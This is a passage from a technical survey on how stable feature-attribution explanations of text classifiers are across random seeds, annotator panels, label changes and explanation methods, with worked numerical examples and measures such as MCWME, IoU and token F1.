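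MCWME = (1/m) Σₛ corr(aₛ, ā₋ₛ)

A value of 1 means the models give the words the same relative importance, and unrelated explanations give values near 0. The table shows invented scores from three models for the text "police beat unarmed man".

| Model | "police" | "beat" | "unarmed" | "man" | Correlation with the average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
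| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.39 |

For model A, the average of the other two rows is 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1. Both this average and A's row have a mean of 0.4. Subtracting that mean leaves −0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 for A, and 0.1, 0, 0.2 and −0.3 for the others. Multiplying the two sets word by word and summing the products gives 0.08. The squared values sum to 0.44 for A and 0.14 for the others, so the correlation is 0.08 / √(0.44 × 0.14), or 0.32.

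The MCWME is (0.32 + 0.58 − 0.39) / 3, or about 0.17. If model C had the same scores as model A, the MCWME would be 0.95. To compute confidence intervals, Bogaert and colleagues apply arctanh to the correlations, average them, and then reverse the transformation. This changes the result from 0.17 to 0.19.

The researcher can also keep only the k highest scores in each explanation and set the rest to zero. With k = 1, the measure shows how far the models agree on the most important word.

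The MCWME can be high even when models are split between different explanations. Suppose that 50 of 100 models give all the relevance in a 50-word text to one word, and the other 50 give it all to a different word. The MCWME is still about 0.69, because each model's explanation resembles half of the average. The MCWME is also higher than a direct comparison of individual models would give. With many models whose explanations are all about equally similar, it is roughly the square root of the correlation between any two of them, so an MCWME of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

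### Experiments that change only the seed

In an early study, *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) examined how a classifier's explanations change when it is retrained with a different random seed. They trained convolutional and recurrent networks, two older designs, with ten seeds each on film reviews, news, medical notes and other texts. On average, 40–60% of the units ranked most important, such as words, differed between seeds.

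Two explanations were compared by taking the top 20% of the words in each and computing the Jaccard distance between the two lists, which is the fraction of distinct words that appear in only one list. Two lists of ten words that share seven contain 13 distinct words, six of which appear in only one list, so their distance is 6/13, or 46%. If the 40–60% figure refers to this distance, two models still shared between about 57% and 75% of their top words.

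The pattern was similar for attention weights, gradients and LIME, so the unreliability of attention weights cannot fully explain it. Madhyastha and Jain made explanations more similar across seeds by averaging the network's weights throughout training. A change in training can therefore reduce the variation, but this result does not show that the explanations are more faithful.

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues in the UCLouvain group fine-tuned the pretrained model CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, with 200 seeds to tell news articles from opinion articles published by the Belgian broadcaster RTBF (*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, 2023; English version 2024). Every run used the same 8,000 training articles, and accuracy on 1,000 test articles ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. To compare models of equal accuracy, they selected the 100 with the closest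 scores, which ranged from 95.0% to 95.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The team then measured how closely the models' explanations correlated with each other on each of two short news texts. For the 100 closest models, the correlation was 0.13 on one text and 0.38 on the other. For the 100 most accurate models, it was 0.15 and 0.42. The correlation therefore differed much more between the texts than between the two groups of models.

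In one of the team's examples, the models trained with three of the seeds all correctly classified an article about a parliamentary motion. The explanations for two of these models emphasised punctuation, quotation marks and conjunctions, while the explanation for the third emphasised nouns such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". A reader who saw only one of these explanations might conclude that the classifier responds to journalistic style or to political subject matter, depending on which one they saw.

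For comparison, the team trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the proportion of adjectives and verbs. Training always reached the same solution, so the explanations never varied, but accuracy was only 88.9%. The seed doesn't affect such a model, though different annotators could still change its training labels and therefore its weights.

Fine-tuning the whole network appears to cause much of the variation. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert and colleagues compared fully fine-tuned models with models in which they fixed the pretrained weights and trained only the output layers. For each of 100 models, they listed the seven highest-scoring words in a 51-word text. The lists from the models with fixed weights contained only ten different words in total, whereas the lists from the fine-tuned models included most of the words in the text.

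*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports that, on student data, feature importance varied much more when the researchers changed the model's seed than when they changed the explanation method's seed.

### Word order, class and task

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) tested what makes explanations more or less stable. For each dataset, they fine-tuned 200 models and kept a set of equivalent ones.

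One experiment used 10,000 ten-word English sentences in two classes, which differed only in whether a sentence contained the name "John" or "James". The 100 retained models were all perfectly accurate, and their explanations were almost identical, with a high score only for the name. When new models were trained on the same sentences with the words shuffled, the explanations were slightly less stable. The difference was statistically significant for all but one of the 80 texts compared.

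In the next experiment, a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. Accuracy could still be perfect, but the MCWME for that class fell to about 0.7. LRP can only score words that are present, and no word in these sentences is a reason for the label. The remaining agreement seems to come partly from position, because words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word tended to get higher scores. A value of 0.7 therefore does not show that the models used the same meaningful evidence.

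Stability differed most between two realistic tasks. In one, the models distinguished astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts with 99.8% accuracy. The other was the French news and opinion task, where accuracy was about 96%. Loncour and colleagues attribute the difference in stability mainly to the more distinctive vocabulary of the scientific abstracts. However, the French articles also differed in language, were longer, and were classified by a different pretrained model, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of vocabulary.

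None of these experiments used moral labels, so applying their results to moral classifiers is an inference. The "nonmoral" class resembles the class without "John" because it is defined by the absence of moral content. Explanations of nonmoral predictions may therefore be less stable than explanations of predictions such as "care". The fallback rule could make this worse because it also assigns "nonmoral" to tweets in which annotators saw moral content but disagreed about the kind.

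The effect of the task suggests that moral classifiers will have less stable explanations than the news classifiers, because moral categories are harder to predict. Moral labels such as "care" could be exceptions. If most tweets with that voted label contain a few words such as "protect", these words could serve much the same purpose as "John". Explanations for "authority" might be less stable if the evidence for it is more varied. Tweets are also short, so their explanations have fewer words on which to differ.

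The labels in the news task came from the publishers rather than from a vote among annotators. Explanations varied even though every model learned from the same undisputed labels. A moral classifier's explanations would also vary in this way, in addition to any variation that a new panel of annotators might cause.

### People and models explaining the same ten texts

People also give different reasons for the same answer. *Explanation Variability in Text Classification* (Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues, 2026) compared this variation with the variation among equivalent models.

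They began with 60 opening passages from French-language Belgian articles. Twenty-six journalism students labeled each passage as news or opinion, rated their confidence, and highlighted the words behind their answer as slightly important, important or very important. All 26 agreed on the label for only 16 passages. The team picked ten of these at random, five from each class, and recruited another 16 people to label them, so 41 or 42 people annotated each of the ten.

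The team also trained CamemBERT with 100 seeds on 8,000 articles and explained the predictions with LRP. The table shows how many people and models chose the publisher's label for each passage. It leaves out people who highlighted nothing.

| Passage, by the publisher's label | People who chose that label | Models that chose it, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| News 1 | 39 of 40 | 100 |
| News 2 | 34 of 40 | 100 |
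| News 3 | 38 of 39 | 100 |
| News 4 | 34 of 36 | 100 |
| News 5 | 41 of 41 | 100 |
| Opinion 1 | 42 of 42 | 100 |
| Opinion 2 | 42 of 42 | 43 |
| Opinion 3 | 40 of 41 | 96 |
| Opinion 4 | 40 of 40 | 100 |
| Opinion 5 | 40 of 40 | 100 |

All 42 people labeled the second opinion passage as opinion, but the models split 43 to 57. People split 34 to 6 on the second news passage, while all 100 models classified it as news. Human disagreement and model instability can therefore occur separately. Earlier studies of offensive and toxic language found that predictions varied more on texts that divided annotators, but that is a tendency across many texts and does not hold for every one.

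The team chose these ten passages because all the students agreed on them, so the passages cannot show how closely the two kinds of disagreement are related in general. The six people who called the second news passage opinion must therefore all have been among the 16 later recruits, and a panel of only journalism students would have recorded no disagreement about it.

The explanations suggest why the passage split the models. The 57 models that predicted news gave high scores to a verb inside a quotation, and some weight to the verb that introduced the quotation and the name of the radio station it came from. The 43 that predicted opinion emphasised "raison", from a phrase meaning "to be right to", along with words linked to strong judgements, such as "unbearable" and "absurd". People also considered "raison" the most important word. The passage contained evidence for both classes, and the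 random seed affected which evidence a model favoured.

Bogaert and colleagues measured stability using only the explanations given for the publisher's label. People agreed more on the single most important word than the models' explanations did. When all the words counted, the gap narrowed, and on some passages the models' explanations were more consistent than people. Much of the agreement between the models' explanations was therefore on less important words, which would not help a reader who looks only at the top few.

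People explained opinion slightly more consistently than news, whereas the models were more consistent on news when all words were included. People may have done better on opinion because its writers use obvious markers of judgement. The models' MCWME levelled off between 0.6 and 0.8 for news, at around 60 words, and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion, at around 20 words.

The evidence people highlighted often differed from what the models weighted most, even for the same label. In one news passage, people highlighted sources, dates and figures, while the models gave more weight to quotation marks and the verb "comments". In one opinion passage, people highlighted verbs such as "mock" and "worry", while the models gave more weight to connecting words such as "however" and "because". People tended to highlight a few continuous phrases, whereas the models' scores were scattered across the text.

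Part of the difference in consistency comes from the format. Model scores are continuous, so each model normally has one highest-scoring word, but a person can mark several words as very important. The team treated each of those words in turn as the person's top choice and averaged the results. It also converted the model scores to the same four levels people had used, counting unmarked words as the lowest. The conversion raised the models' agreement on the top word and lowered their agreement over all the words, bringing both figures closer to the human ones. As the team acknowledges, grouping scores into a few levels creates ties, which can raise correlations without making the underlying reasoning more similar.

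The comparison shows that whether people or models appear to give more consistent explanations can depend on how many words a researcher counts and how the scores are recorded. It covers only ten passages, one language model, one explanation method and one task, so it does not establish which are more consistent in general.

### Explanations after training on wrong labels

Changing the training labels resembles changing an annotator's vote more closely than changing the random seed does. The main experiments that changed labels used images. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs with 10% of the training labels reversed. They then compared its attribution for a training image it had learned with the wrong label to the attribution from a network that had learned the same image with the correct label.

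The attributions looked much alike. Their visual similarity, measured with an index called SSIM on which 1 means identical, was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods tested, including LIME, SHAP and two versions of LRP. A developer would have had difficulty telling from the attributions which images had wrong labels.

One possible reason is that the network had not learned many of the wrong labels. A network that ignored all of them could reach at most 90% accuracy against the altered training labels. The reported training accuracy was 93.2%, so if the team scored it against those labels, the network reproduced at least about a third of the wrong ones. Another possible reason is that a map showing only the size of each attribution score can hide a change in direction. If an animal's head first counts as evidence for "bird" and later for "dog", the map will highlight the head both times.

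Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to judge whether such classifiers were ready for sale, showing them the images, predictions and attributions. Participants rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

An earlier experiment changed the labels much more drastically. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, shuffled all the training labels, so that they had no systematic connection with the images. They trained networks until these had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, although on new images the networks could only guess. They then compared the explanations with those from networks trained on the true labels. The results for images of handwritten digits differed by method:

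| Explanation method | Effect of training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| Gradient, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image | The explanation changed substantially |
| GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer | The highlighted areas changed and became more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients | The explanation changed but still highlighted most of the digit |
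| Integrated gradients, and gradient multiplied by input | Many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained visible |

When an explanation method multiplies the gradient by the input, the digit's outline stays visible even if the gradients are random. The background pixels in these images are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the network has learned, and only the digit can receive nonzero scores. Words have no blank background of this kind, so the results for particular methods may not carry over to text.

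### Why an unchanged explanation is not necessarily a good one

Adebayo and colleagues compare the methods whose output changed little in their 2018 tests to an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using any trained model. An edge detector's output can look like a sensible explanation, but retraining the classifier never changes it.

A similar program for moral text could highlight every word on a list of moral terms, such as "protect", "betray" and "unjust". Its explanations would be identical for every seed and every panel of annotators. They would often look plausible but contain no information about the classifier.

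If an explanation stays the same after a classifier is retrained on different labels, the classifier may be using the same words as before. But the explanation method may also be insensitive to changes in the classifier, or the comparison may have missed a change such as a reversed sign. To tell which, a researcher has to test the classifier itself, for example by deleting the highlighted words from the input and comparing the effect on the output before and after retraining.

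A large change doesn't prove that an explanation method is good either. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, studied a related test that replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, starting from the output. Explanations that change the most score best on this test, so a method that returned random noise would score extremely well. The same objection applies to tests with shuffled labels if researchers simply reward low similarity between explanations.

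Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful explanation can stay partly the same when the network's weights change. If the early layers do not respond to some part of the input, no change in the later layers can make that part matter, and its score should remain near zero. In their experiments, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on the random-weights test but did better than gradient-based methods when parts of the image were blurred and the effect on the output was measured. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats both randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

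How much an explanation should change depends on how much the classifier changed. Relabelling one tweet can noticeably change the weight of a rare word while hardly affecting that of a common one, and a faithful attribution should change to match.

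## Separating the effects of annotators, training runs and explanation methods

Suppose a research team relabels its tweets with a new panel of annotators, retrains its classifier and runs SHAP again. The attribution of the word "officer" to the label "harm" falls from 0.54 to 0.20. The new labels could have caused the fall, but so could the new training seed or the new sample of word subsets in SHAP. To tell these causes apart, the team has to repeat each step several times while keeping the earlier steps fixed.

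### A nested experiment

Statisticians call a suitable design nested, because each repetition sits inside a repetition of the step before:

1. Draw several panels from the same pool of annotators and take a separate vote for each, so that the same tweets have several sets of labels.
2. Train several classifiers on each set of labels, with different seeds.
3. Run the explainer several times on each classifier, always on the same test tweet.

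The team should explain the same label, such as "harm", every time, even when a model predicts a different one. The UCLouvain group compared explanations only on texts that all its models labelled the same way. Doing that here would discard the tweets on which a new panel of annotators changed the prediction.

The variance of one word's attribution φ is then the sum of a panel part, a seed part and an explainer part:

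Var(φ) = σ²(panel) + σ²(seed) + σ²(explainer)

The panel part is the variance in average attribution between panels. The seed part is the variance between classifiers trained on the same labels, and the explainer part is the variance between explainer runs on the same classifier. The table gives invented attributions for "officer" from two panels, with two seeds for each panel and two SHAP runs for each classifier.

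| Panel | Seed | First SHAP run | Second SHAP run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A | 2 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| B | 3 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| B | 4 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The estimated variance of two values is half their squared difference. The two SHAP runs always differ by 0.04, so the estimated variance due to the explainer is 0.04²/2 = 0.0008.

The averages for the two seeds differ by 0.20 under panel A and 0.16 under panel B, which gives variances of 0.0200 and 0.0128, with a mean of 0.0164. Each seed's average combines two SHAP runs, so SHAP contributes 0.0008/2 = 0.0004 of this, which leaves 0.0160 for the seeds.

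The two panel averages, 0.46 and 0.26, have a variance of 0.0200. Each average combines two seeds, so seeds and SHAP together contribute 0.0164/2 = 0.0082 of that variance. The remaining 0.0118 is the panel part.

The seed accounts for 56% of the total of 0.0286, the panel for 41% and SHAP for 3%. Without the corrections, the panel's contribution would have appeared larger than the seed's (0.0200 against 0.0164).

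Two panels are far too few for a real experiment, and adding seeds cannot make up for having too few panels. Even with 20 panels, the standard error of the estimated variance between panel averages would be about a third of that variance, if the averages are normally distributed. Twenty panels with five seeds each would require training 100 classifiers, which is feasible, since the UCLouvain group has trained 200 for a single dataset.

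### Redrawing a panel from its recorded votes

The best way to get new panels is to have new people label the tweets. Reusing the recorded votes is cheaper. For a tweet with three votes, the researcher draws from those votes three times at random, with replacement, and takes the majority.

If the recorded vote was two to one for harm, each draw has a two-thirds chance of being "harm". The probability that harm wins again is

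3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) + (2/3)³ = 20/27

When three votes are redrawn with replacement from the original three, a label with a two-to-one majority flips in 7/27 of the redraws, or about 26%. A unanimous label never flips, although a fourth person might have dissented. If 80% of possible annotators would mark a tweet as harm, a panel of three is unanimous for harm 51% of the time. A new panel would reject that label about 10% of the time, but redrawing from the unanimous votes would put this rate at zero.

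The error is largest for the tweets that divide people most. When 40% of people would mark harm, two new panels of three disagree 45.6% of the time, but redrawing the votes of a single panel changes its label only 18.7% of the time, averaged over all possible panels. When 90% would mark harm, redrawing slightly overstates the instability, changing the label 7.0% of the time, while new panels disagree 5.4% of the time. A nested experiment that relied on redrawn votes would therefore probably underestimate how much instability comes from the choice of panel for disputed tweets.

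A researcher can allow for disagreement that the votes don't show by assuming, before looking at them, that the share of annotators who would apply the label is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A unanimous label then flips in about 14% of redraws, and a two-to-one label in about 37%. This assumption suits a rare label such as purity poorly, because almost nobody would apply it to most tweets.

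The result also depends on whether the researcher redraws individual votes or whole annotators. An annotator who readily marks authority affects many tweets in the same direction. If the researcher redraws each tweet's votes separately, that annotator's influence varies at random from tweet to tweet, and much of it cancels out. Redrawing whole annotators preserves each person's labeling habits across tweets. In the Twitter corpus, however, the panels are small and come from separate clusters of annotators, so the researcher has few substitutes to draw from. Removing one member from a panel of three leaves two votes, which can tie.

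### Model and explainer variation in SHAP

Hwang and colleagues compared the effects of the training seed and the explainer seed on their tabular data, without an annotator level.

SHAP replaces the features it treats as absent with values from a sample of background rows. If x is the case to explain and S is the set of features that stay, then

v(S) = average of f(x's values for S, z's values for the rest) over the background rows z

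For example, to estimate how much a good payment history helped a loan applicant, SHAP compares predictions that use the applicant's history with predictions that substitute other people's. The result changes with the sample of people, because their histories differ. The team mostly used background samples of 100 rows, a size common in SHAP's official tutorials.

One study tested decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and two kinds of neural network on four datasets. In one set of runs, it kept the trained model fixed and ran the explainer with five different seeds. In another, it kept the explainer's settings fixed and retrained the model with different seeds. Each set produced five explanations for every test case, and the study compared all ten pairs.

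On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, although this varied by model. On the two large datasets, rerunning SHAP changed them more, probably because models trained on more examples differ less from one another. The team did not combine every model seed with every explainer seed or calculate each source's share of the variance, so the results show only which source had the larger effect.

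### Close scores with different top words

The amount of disagreement depends heavily on the measure used. The most familiar is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two sets of scores. The table shows two invented explanations of the text "police dragged unarmed student off bus".

| Word | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| dragged | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| unarmed | 0.10 | 0.07 |
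| police | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| student | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| bus | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| off | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Every score changes by 0.03, so the distance is √(6 × 0.03²), or about 0.07. Yet the top three words are "dragged", "unarmed" and "police" in the first run and "student", "bus" and "off" in the second. A reader who saw only the top three would see two explanations with no words in common. If one word's score instead fell from 0.60 to 0.40 and nothing else changed, the distance would be 0.20, but the top three could stay the same.

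Neither measure is wrong. In the example, all six words contribute about equally, and a list of three hides that.

Hwang and colleagues found this pattern in their data. The table gives results from running SHAP with randomly sampled background rows on their FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. The trained model stayed the same, so the differences come from rerunning SHAP.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs of runs with different top three features | Pairs of runs with a different top feature |
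|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On all four datasets, the share of pairs whose distance exceeded the team's threshold rounded to 0%. To set the threshold, the team built a randomised baseline by dividing a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random, with most of it going to a leading group, and calculated the typical distance between two such divisions. For a dataset with ten features, the threshold's lowest value works out at about 0.125. For the rankings baseline, the team shuffled one ordering of the features, with larger departures from it less likely.

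The ranking threshold is easier to exceed than the distance threshold. Two explanations exceed the distance threshold only if they differ about as much as random divisions of the scores, but they exceed the ranking threshold as soon as one of the top three features changes. On German Credit, the ranking threshold was an average distance of 0.298, which implies that at least 30% of the randomly shuffled pairs also had different top threes, so the observed 28% is no worse than random shuffling. The frequencies in the table are easier to interpret than the contrast with 0%. On Give Me Some Credit, the top feature changed in 42.9% of pairs, which is a serious instability.

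The loan applicant whose two explanations shared no top factor was an extreme case. For the median German Credit applicant, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of five runs. For the extreme applicant, no feature ranked in the top three in more than three runs, and credit history ranged from third place to eleventh. The model was still 94% confident in its prediction for this applicant, so high confidence does not guarantee a stable explanation.

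Using more background data made SHAP's top three features more consistent. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs of explanations with different top three features fell from 49% with 100 background rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, it rounded to zero when SHAP used all the training data. On German Credit, 9–13% of pairs for the neural networks still differed with all the training data, except with one sampling method. This disagreement remained because SHAP evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets of the 16 features.

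Text is closer to the German Credit case. An explainer can replace absent words with a fixed placeholder, as Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) did for several methods in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. It then doesn't need to sample background rows, but a typical tweet still has too many subsets of words for SHAP to evaluate them all. The percentages from tabular data are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect on tweets, but explanations will still vary if the explainer samples subsets.

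A team could also lower the explainer part of the variation without improving the explanations. Hwang and colleagues tried replacing the random rows with a K-means summary of the training data, and SHAP's results varied much less between runs. But the summary also changed the quantity SHAP was estimating. On Give Me Some Credit with a decision tree, the top three features differed from those computed with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows.

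### Disagreement between attribution methods

An explanation method that uses no sampling has an explainer part of zero, but choosing a different method could still change the result. A researcher can measure the effect of this choice by applying several methods to every classifier in the nested experiment.

Neely and colleagues compared explanation methods using Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the correlation between LIME and Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, ranged from 0.105 to 0.286 across five datasets. At 0.105, the two methods rank about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The highest correlations, up to 0.60, were between a method and a version of SHAP built on it.

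Kendall's tau counts every word, including those that hardly matter. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) compared only the highest-scoring words. It applied six methods to one DistilBERT model trained for natural language inference, so differences between training runs could not affect the comparison. The agreement score is the share of methods that selected a word, averaged over all words that at least one method selected. If two methods each select four words, they score (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/6, or 0.67, when they share two words and 0.5 when they share none.

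LIME and a version of SHAP agreed most, especially on the first few words. Pairs that included Integrated Gradients or "gradient times input" agreed least. For most pairs, agreement rose as the researchers compared more words, so comparing two words per text can lead to a different conclusion than comparing ten.

*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) investigates why explanation methods disagree. Average agreement between two methods was 0.61, only slightly above the 0.54 expected from choosing four words at random. Integrated Gradients agreed less with every other method than with a shuffled copy of its own scores.

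Part of the disagreement came from methods selecting different words in the same phrase. The researchers examined two-word phrases, such as "the ships", that several methods had picked out. The plain gradient method nearly always selected the noun, and in about half of those cases "gradient times input" selected "the". When the researchers compared whole phrases, agreement rose to 0.69, against 0.57 by chance. For moral labels, comparing whole phrases could hide an important difference. In "unarmed man", one method might select "unarmed" and another "man", but only "unarmed" suggests why violence against him would be unjust.

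Some explanation methods also favour certain positions regardless of the text. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 symbols with random labels, using ten seeds. The classifiers had nothing to learn, so no position should have been systematically important. For each method, they recorded the position of the highest-scoring symbol, combined the results over the seeds, and measured how far these positions were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. For ModernBERT on sequences of full stops and commas, plain gradients scored 0.66 and strongly favoured the start of the sequence, while LIME scored 0.07. Both methods explained the same classifiers, so the gap must come from the methods.

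The preferred positions also differed between seeds by more than random noise could explain. On a realistic task, detecting statements about cause and effect, Kamp and colleagues found that the highest-scoring word came from much the same part of the text whatever the seed. However, they divided each text into only three sentences, which makes agreement more likely.

In all six comparisons on random sequences, the method whose preferred positions differed most from those of the others was also the most biased. An explanation that differs from the rest is therefore suspect, but agreement between methods does not show that they are right. LIME and SHAP both work by removing words, so they could agree because they share a weakness.

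### The missing test of annotators

A limited search found no published study that drew a new panel of annotators, retrained the classifier and measured the change in its attributions, for moral or other subjective labels. The claim that a new panel would change a moral classifier's explanations is therefore an inference from how changed labels affect simple models. It is unknown how large the effect is in a fine-tuned language model, or whether it exceeds the effect of changing the random seed.

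In the closest experiment, *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained hate-speech classifiers on voted labels and on soft labels, then scored the resulting explanations. They used one fixed seed and only the original annotators, so the study cannot estimate how much the results vary with the seed or the choice of annotators. They also changed the human rationales that guided the model's attention during training, so the labels were not the only difference.

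Their results suggest that details such as the formula for the training penalty matter. On English posts, the overlap between one training method's explanations and human rationales was 0.651 when the method used voted labels and rationales. When it used soft ones, the overlap was 0.681 or 0.474, depending on the penalty formula. These figures are averages over the test set, so they do not show how much the explanation of any particular post changed.

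*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts from the same English dataset on which annotators disagreed about whether the language was hateful or merely offensive. Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 73.1% highlighted substantially overlapping words, and pairs who chose the same label overlapped about as much. A classifier might rely on different words from those people highlight. But if it also relied on the same words under both labels, a new panel of annotators could reverse the signs of those words' attributions without changing their ranks. A direct test should therefore compare both signs and ranks.

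## Scoring explanations when people disagree about the right answer

When two classifiers explain the same tweet differently, researchers use plausibility and faithfulness scores to judge which explanation is better. Disagreement among annotators can change both scores, even though only the plausibility score requires a human rationale.

### Token overlap, token F1 and AUPRC

The most common scores come from *ERASER*, in which DeYoung and colleagues proposed a standard set. Let M be the set of words that an explanation selects and H the set that a person highlighted. Token overlap, also known as intersection over union (IoU) or Jaccard similarity, is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

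IoU = |M ∩ H| / |M ∪ H|

Token F1 combines precision, the share of the selected words that the person also highlighted, with recall, the share of the person's words that the explanation selected:

token F1 = 2|M ∩ H| / (|M| + |H|)

If an explanation selects "beat" and "unarmed" and a person highlights "unarmed" and "man", IoU is 1/3 and token F1 is 1/2. On a single text, each score can be calculated from the other, because token F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

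Over many texts, token F1 and the IoU match rate can rank explanation methods differently, because DeYoung and colleagues count an explanation as a match only if its IoU is above 0.5. Suppose one method has an IoU of 0.49 on every tweet, while another has 0.51 on half of the tweets and zero on the rest. The first method never produces a match, but its average token F1 is 0.66. The second produces a match on half of the tweets, with an average token F1 of 0.34.

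Both scores need a definite set of selected words, but an attribution gives every word a number. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) uses the whole ranking of words by these numbers. A program takes the top word, then the top two, and so on, and records precision and recall each time. AUPRC is roughly the average of the precision values recorded when each highlighted word enters the list. If a person highlighted the second- and third-ranked words, those values are 1/2 and 2/3, so AUPRC is about 0.58.

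Even a useless explanation scores above zero. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) presents about 20,000 English posts labelled for hate speech, with rationales for the hateful and offensive ones. Annotators highlighted about 5.5 words per post, and the average post had about 23, so an explanation that selected every word would have an IoU of about 0.23 and a token F1 of about 0.38.

### Three annotators with different rationales

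Suppose three annotators label the invented tweet "Beat unarmed protesters? Cowards!" as harm. With the words numbered 1 to 4, one annotator highlights {1, 2}, another {2, 3} and the third {4}. Only "unarmed" has two votes, so the majority rationale is {2}. The table gives the IoU of four possible explanations.

| Explanation | Against the majority, {2} | Against {1, 2} | Against {2, 3} | Against {4} | Average over the three people |
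|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.44 |
| {2} | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| {4} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

An explanation that selects only "unarmed" scores best against the majority rationale, although nobody gave that word alone as their reason. The explanation "beat unarmed" has the highest average score across the three people, and highlighting the entire tweet has a higher average than highlighting only "unarmed". If a researcher takes the best match with any annotator, both "beat unarmed" and "cowards" get a perfect score.

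The threshold makes the result even more fragile. "Beat unarmed" has an IoU of exactly 0.5 against the majority rationale, which counts as a failure because the IoU must be above 0.5. If the annotator who highlighted "cowards" had also highlighted "beat", the majority rationale would be {1, 2} and the same explanation would match it exactly.

The number of annotators matters too, as it does when people vote on labels. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) kept each word that at least half of the available annotators highlighted. With three rationales, a word needs two votes. With two, it needs only one, so the "majority" rationale contains every word that either person chose. Posts in HateXplain have two or three rationales, so this rule is stricter for some posts than for others.

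### Annotators who chose a different label

Mathew and colleagues had three people label each post, then collected rationales only for posts that the majority considered hateful or offensive. Annotators who labeled a post "normal" did not have to highlight anything. The team could not always get the original annotators to supply the rationales, so a rationale may come from someone who never chose the label it supports. The team also set aside 919 posts on which all three annotators chose different labels, so scores on the remaining posts don't measure the quality of explanations for the most disputed ones.

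A moral corpus would have the same difficulty. If two people label a tweet "harm" and a third labels it "nonmoral", the third has no rationale for "harm". If the researcher leaves this person out, the reference doesn't show the disagreement. If the researcher counts the missing rationale as an empty set, every explanation scores zero against that annotator, and even an explanation that perfectly matches the other two annotators averages only 0.67. An annotator who chose "cheating" would have a rationale, but it would explain that label rather than "harm".

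Empty rationales can also inflate agreement. The instructions for *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate-speech dataset, require annotators to mark every word in a non-hateful post as 0. If two annotators consider a post harmless, their rationales agree on every word, even though neither has given a reason. An agreement coefficient that includes such posts partly measures agreement on labels.

People can highlight the same words and still reason differently. In the hate-speech data discussed earlier, most pairs of annotators who disagreed about the label highlighted overlapping words. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) examined written reasons. Its annotators judged whether a statement followed from a text and, separately, from an image. The label changed while the reason stayed the same in only 14 of 850 pairs of explanations. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the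 contrast would make sense if highlights show where people found evidence and not how they interpreted it.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues measure faithfulness by deleting words. Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label for text x, and let r be the words that the explanation selects. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

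A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words it marks as important should reduce the classifier's confidence. It should also have low sufficiency, because those words alone should nearly reproduce the prediction.

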